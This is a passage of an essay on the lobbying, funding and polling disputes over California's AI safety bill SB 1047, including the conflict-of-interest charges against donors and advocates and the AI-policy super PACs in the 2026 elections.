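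Hendrycks answered on social media that the audits were like those of the accounting firm PwC, in that the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan, not whether the tests were good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he had no part in any such work. Gorrell was unconvinced. He pointed out that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", and that having no plan to sell audits was not a promise never to do so.

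On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it had no position on the bill and that it was not, and would not become, a compliance auditing company. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance" of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The mandatory audits were a poor basis for the accusation. The version of the bill that reached the privacy committee in June would only have set up an "optional" state scheme for accrediting auditors. The committee made audits compulsory, four months after Wiener introduced the bill. The committee's analysis does not record who asked for the change. The Action Fund could have encouraged it, but the critics offered no evidence that it did.

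Gorrell's point about testing tools was stronger, and Gray Swan's denials were mostly about audits. The duty to test models came from Wiener and his sponsors, and any company that sold such tests could have gained customers from it. Hendrycks therefore had a potential conflict of interest while he held his stake in Gray Swan and campaigned for the bill. He gave up the stake nine days after the launch and a month before the final votes, but only once the press had noticed it.

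The $20 million sometimes mentioned in this dispute refers to equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that Hendrycks says he turned down. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away roughly that much equity in an AI company. He then corrected himself in a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, explaining that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less.

### Money or belief

Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety since 2023. He told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. After the veto, he began advising Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and told Goldman that it would pay him $12 a year. These terms make it unlikely that he was mainly after money.

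His beliefs explain his conduct better. He told TIME that an international AI arms race would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that killed most or all of humanity. Someone who believes that might well start a company to make AI safer and also lobby for a safety law, without doing either for the sake of the other.

Ball raised another possible reward, that people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the most obvious source of such jobs, from the bill, but the Action Fund kept supporting it. However, the final text kept the supervising board and enlarged it from five members to nine, so some influential posts would have remained.

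The donors had a financial interest in Anthropic, which named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz among the others when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. But an investor thinking only of those shares would have had little reason to pay for the campaign for SB 1047. The bill would have placed the same duties on Anthropic as on its largest rivals. Goldman reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that such regulation was coming too early, and the company then lobbied to weaken the bill.

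## Endorsements, polls and spending on both sides

In June 2024, when the bill was before the Assembly, its list of registered supporters largely matched the critics' description. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis listed 36 organisations besides the three sponsors. Many were AI safety groups, AI safety student clubs, or small startups and investment firms. At least four (Apart Research, FAR AI, MATS and The Future Society) won awards from Tallinn in SFF's 2024 round, which ties them to EA donors in the broad sense. The few large groups with other concerns were mainly SEIU California, which represents service workers, the Latino Community Foundation, and a state branch of the progressive network Indivisible.

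The coalition was much broader by the day of the veto. The sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, food workers, iron workers, the state labour federation, the National Organization for Women (NOW), the family group Parents Together, and more than 70 academics. SAG-AFTRA and NOW wrote to Newsom only after the bill had passed. By then Ball had already claimed that nearly everyone relevant outside the EA community opposed it, which was closer to the truth when he said it than a month later.

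### Who the supporters were

SFF's two lists of Tallinn's grants for 2024 include no payment to SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, NOW or Parents Together. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) describes these groups' own reasons for wanting the bill. SAG-AFTRA, which has 160,000 members, had made AI a central issue in its 2023 strike, and it complained in its letter of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women, compared unregulated AI to the harm social media had done to children.

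SB 1047 would have done little about deepfakes or social media. Ball raised this after the veto, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI". He said some of them dismissed the possibility altogether and backed the bill because they disliked AI in general.

Ball was probably right about many of the actors' motives. Alexander, who supported the bill, also thought the union's letter made it sound willing to back almost any law against AI, though he saw more interest in existential risk in a later open letter from artists. More than 120 actors and producers signed that letter, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. But Ball's point is about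 why the actors supported the bill, and he accepts that they did. Political coalitions often include people with different motives, and Calvin of the Action Fund had told KQED that nobody needed to believe in a murderous AI to support the bill. The actors' signatures can't show that fear of catastrophe had spread to Hollywood. And if Encode Justice had to recruit the actors, they might not have come forward without a sponsor to organise them.

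Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill on the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, according to his office. Neither of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists for 2024 shows a grant for Hinton's work. The largest gift that SFF's Initiative Committee made that year was $4 million from Tallinn to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, for a project called Safe AI for Humanity. SFF gives only the year, so the gift may have come before or after Bengio's endorsement. But both men had warned publicly about AI in 2023, and a 2024 grant cannot explain views they already held.

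Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so signers who still worked there were contradicting their employer. These signers were paid from outside the donors' network, but Ball could reasonably have counted many of them as insiders because of their beliefs.

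Elon Musk did not depend on grants, and his company, xAI, might have been subject to the law. He did have a personal link to a sponsor, since Hendrycks advised xAI. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that Musk endorsed the bill days after discussing it with Hendrycks. Anthropic stopped just short of an endorsement, writing after the August amendments that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The company is a poor example of independent support because Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its investors, though its lobbying suggests that it was not taking direction from them.

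Tallinn's money also went to an opponent of the bill, a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the foundation warning that the bill could jeopardise America's lead in AI. In the 2024 round, SFF recommended $518,000 for the foundation, about ten times what it recommended for Encode Justice. Tallinn evidently didn't make support for SB 1047 a condition of his grants.

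### The pollster and the artists' project

Tallinn made other grants in 2024 that invite suspicion because of who received them. He gave $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls the public about AI, and $1.2 million, in gifts of $700,000 and $500,000, to the HitRecord AI Safety Project. HitRecord is the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company. Alexander calls him a long-time effective altruist and names him among the cause's allies in show business. All three gifts came through the Initiative Committee.

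AIPI published its first poll on SB 1047 in July 2024 and at least three more by mid-September. SFF lists the $300,000 as general support and gives no month, so it is unclear whether the money arrived before any of the polls. AIPI also won $142,000 in SFF's regular round, but only $10,000 of that was paid early, and the rest probably came too late to pay for polling on the bill.

The case against HitRecord is much weaker. The gifts it received were also for general support and listed without a month, and SFF's list does not mention the bill. No evidence has emerged that the project worked on SB 1047 or helped gather the artists' signatures. Gordon-Levitt's sympathies make a connection conceivable, but he could have supported the bill regardless of his company's grant.

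### What the polls measured

Both the sponsors and their opponents claimed public support. The Action Fund commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Interviewers described a proposal under which companies would test powerful AI for dangers such as biological weapons and add "reasonable safeguards" if they found a problem. They gave respondents no argument against it, and 77 percent approved.

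The California Chamber of Commerce responded with a poll whose wording leaned much further the other way. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reproduces the questions. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The question gave no reason to support the bill and left out that the rules applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Even so, opponents of the bill fell short of a majority.

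Wiener called this a "push poll question", meaning one designed to change opinions rather than measure them. A Democratic strategist with no role in the bill told The American Prospect that it was "really badly biased". The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill's text on penalties. The Chamber had promoted the result in a Politico newsletter before it released the full questions.

AIPI's polls were better, though AIPI was not neutral. It says it exists to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. AIPI's *New Poll* found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against in July, and the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the result. The question, which appears in the detailed tables from AIPI (2024), included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering" and the worry that small developers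 would suffer most. In early August AIPI's *Poll* put support at 65 percent, and a survey later that month put it at 70.

After criticism of the earlier surveys, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new set of questions with Ball. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording. The questions described the audits, the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. They then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would hurt open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

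| Poll of California voters, 2024 | Behind the poll | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Action Fund | 800 | none against | 77% / not published |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | not published in its summary | both sides | 59% / 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 | against only | 28% / 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | AIPI and Ball | 1,018 | both sides, jointly worded | 62% / 25% |

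Two polls of likely voters in the same state, taken less than three months apart, found 77 percent support for the bill and then 28 percent. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much. Few respondents probably knew about the bill before the pollster described it, so each poll mostly measured reactions to the pollster's summary. The margins of error, three to four points, account only for chance in who answered, and the wording had a much larger effect.

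The September poll is the most useful because an opponent of the bill had agreed to the question. It is good evidence that Californians, Republicans as well as Democrats, tended to favour the bill when they heard a fair summary. But some of the support was weak. When the pollsters set out longer arguments from both camps, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters. When they named prominent people on each side, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. Those questions took a different form, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest a long public campaign would have narrowed the gap.

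The polls also can't show how much voters cared. In the sponsors' poll, 61 percent called AI safety rules a very important priority for the state, but the published summary doesn't show them comparing AI with housing or crime. Such approval counts against the idea that the public rejected the bill, but it doesn't mean that voters had asked for it. The sponsors treated approval as active support when their release after the veto counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition. They had made a similar claim from a national survey. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) announced that 80 percent of registered American voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, though most of them had probably never heard of it.

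### The accusations against the opponents

Just as opponents pointed to EA donors, the bill's supporters pointed to venture capital, mainly a16z. The firm hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and urged voters to contact their legislators. *Lies and deception*, by Lovely and a co-author, accused the firm of spreading two falsehoods. One was that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly cause harm, when the bill at that time asked for "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean certainty. The other was that a mandatory "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, although Wiener had already amended the bill to address that concern.

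Lovely wrote much of the reporting on the opponents' campaign, and he is not neutral, since Alexander describes him as an effective altruist. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) also concluded that opponents had misdescribed the bill's standard of certainty, its kill switch, its perjury rule and the range of developers affected.

Y Combinator organised a letter in which dozens of startup founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", a claim based on the bill's perjury rule. Wiener called the warning "categorically false". The penalty applied only to people who deliberately lied to the state.

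Supporters also accused the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of hiding an interest. She attacked the kill switch in a Fortune article, which former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight California Democrats in Congress relied on when they opposed the bill. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that a16z had recently invested in Li's billion-dollar startup and that Fortune's readers were not told. This was a lapse, because politicians cited her as an independent expert. But neither a16z's investment nor Tallinn's gift to Mila shows that the funders dictated Li's article or Bengio's views.

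Lovely calculated that three of the House members who signed the letter had together received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill. That total includes donations from ordinary employees. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they might well have opposed the bill without the donations.

Neither side appears to have run a fake grassroots campaign, since both named their organisers. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) listed the groups that joined it, and the sponsors put their names on the bill. Both sides were less open about money. AIPI's announcement of the September poll describes AIPI's mission at length but doesn't mention Tallinn, although SFF publishes his grants. Neither Binder's summary nor Rosenblatt's memo identifies who commissioned the survey.

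Both sides also made their coalitions look broader than they were. Student AI safety clubs lengthened the list of supporters, while the opponents' list in June included trade groups for land title companies and traffic barricades, industries unlikely to train a model costing $100 million. The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 people had called Newsom's office and more than 7,000 had signed a petition by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. These numbers are small for a state of about 39 million people, but nobody has produced evidence that the callers or signatures were fake.

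### Lobbying money

California's lobbying reports allow only a rough comparison of spending, because organisations must disclose their total for each quarter but not what they spent on each bill. The totals are most misleading for Google, which reported more than $10.7 million for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total in a decade. CalMatters (2024) found that $9.75 million of this went to two associations, which spent nearly all of it on advertising and media consulting against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for all of Google's other lobbying that quarter, including on SB 1047, so the full $10.7 million greatly overstates what Google spent to defeat the bill.

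Other companies reported spending much less. OpenAI lobbied state officials for the first time in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The same analysis found that a16z spent a record $300,000 in 2025, so the firm must have spent less in 2024. Y Combinator also hired its first California lobbyist to lobby on the bill. These figures exclude the cost of open letters, articles and informal contacts with politicians, which made up much of the opponents' campaign.

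CalMatters gives no state total for the Action Fund. The closest available figure is the $501,237 in lobbying fees on its 2024 federal tax return, but that amount also covers work in Washington. Even if only a third of it went to Sacramento, the Action Fund spent more on lobbying there than OpenAI did. The sponsors therefore had professional lobbying too, although some of their supporters implied otherwise. But the opponents also included the Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations, which together had far more resources. The reports don't show how much of those resources they used against this bill.

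### The quarrel in the 2026 elections

The two camps later moved from lobbying to elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising), favours light regulation of AI. Its backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025 to support candidates who want stronger rules. By October 2026 it had spent more than $24 million on the elections, including $3.5 million to support Wiener's run for Pelosi's House seat.

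Critics of the safety movement made almost the same charge again. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in the partisan newsletter Dossier, accused Humans First, a group courting conservatives, of being a fake grassroots movement that EA donors had built.

The better-documented complaint concerned Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors but funds three super PACs that do. Anthropic gave it $20 million but barred the use of that money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of what the super PACs received must therefore have come from other, unnamed donors. Leading the Future disclosed the donors to its super PACs, but it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not disclose its own.

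The safety campaigners were less open about their donors than their opponents were. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who appears in the public filings because he gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He said he gave the money to counter political spending by a16z and OpenAI's backers.
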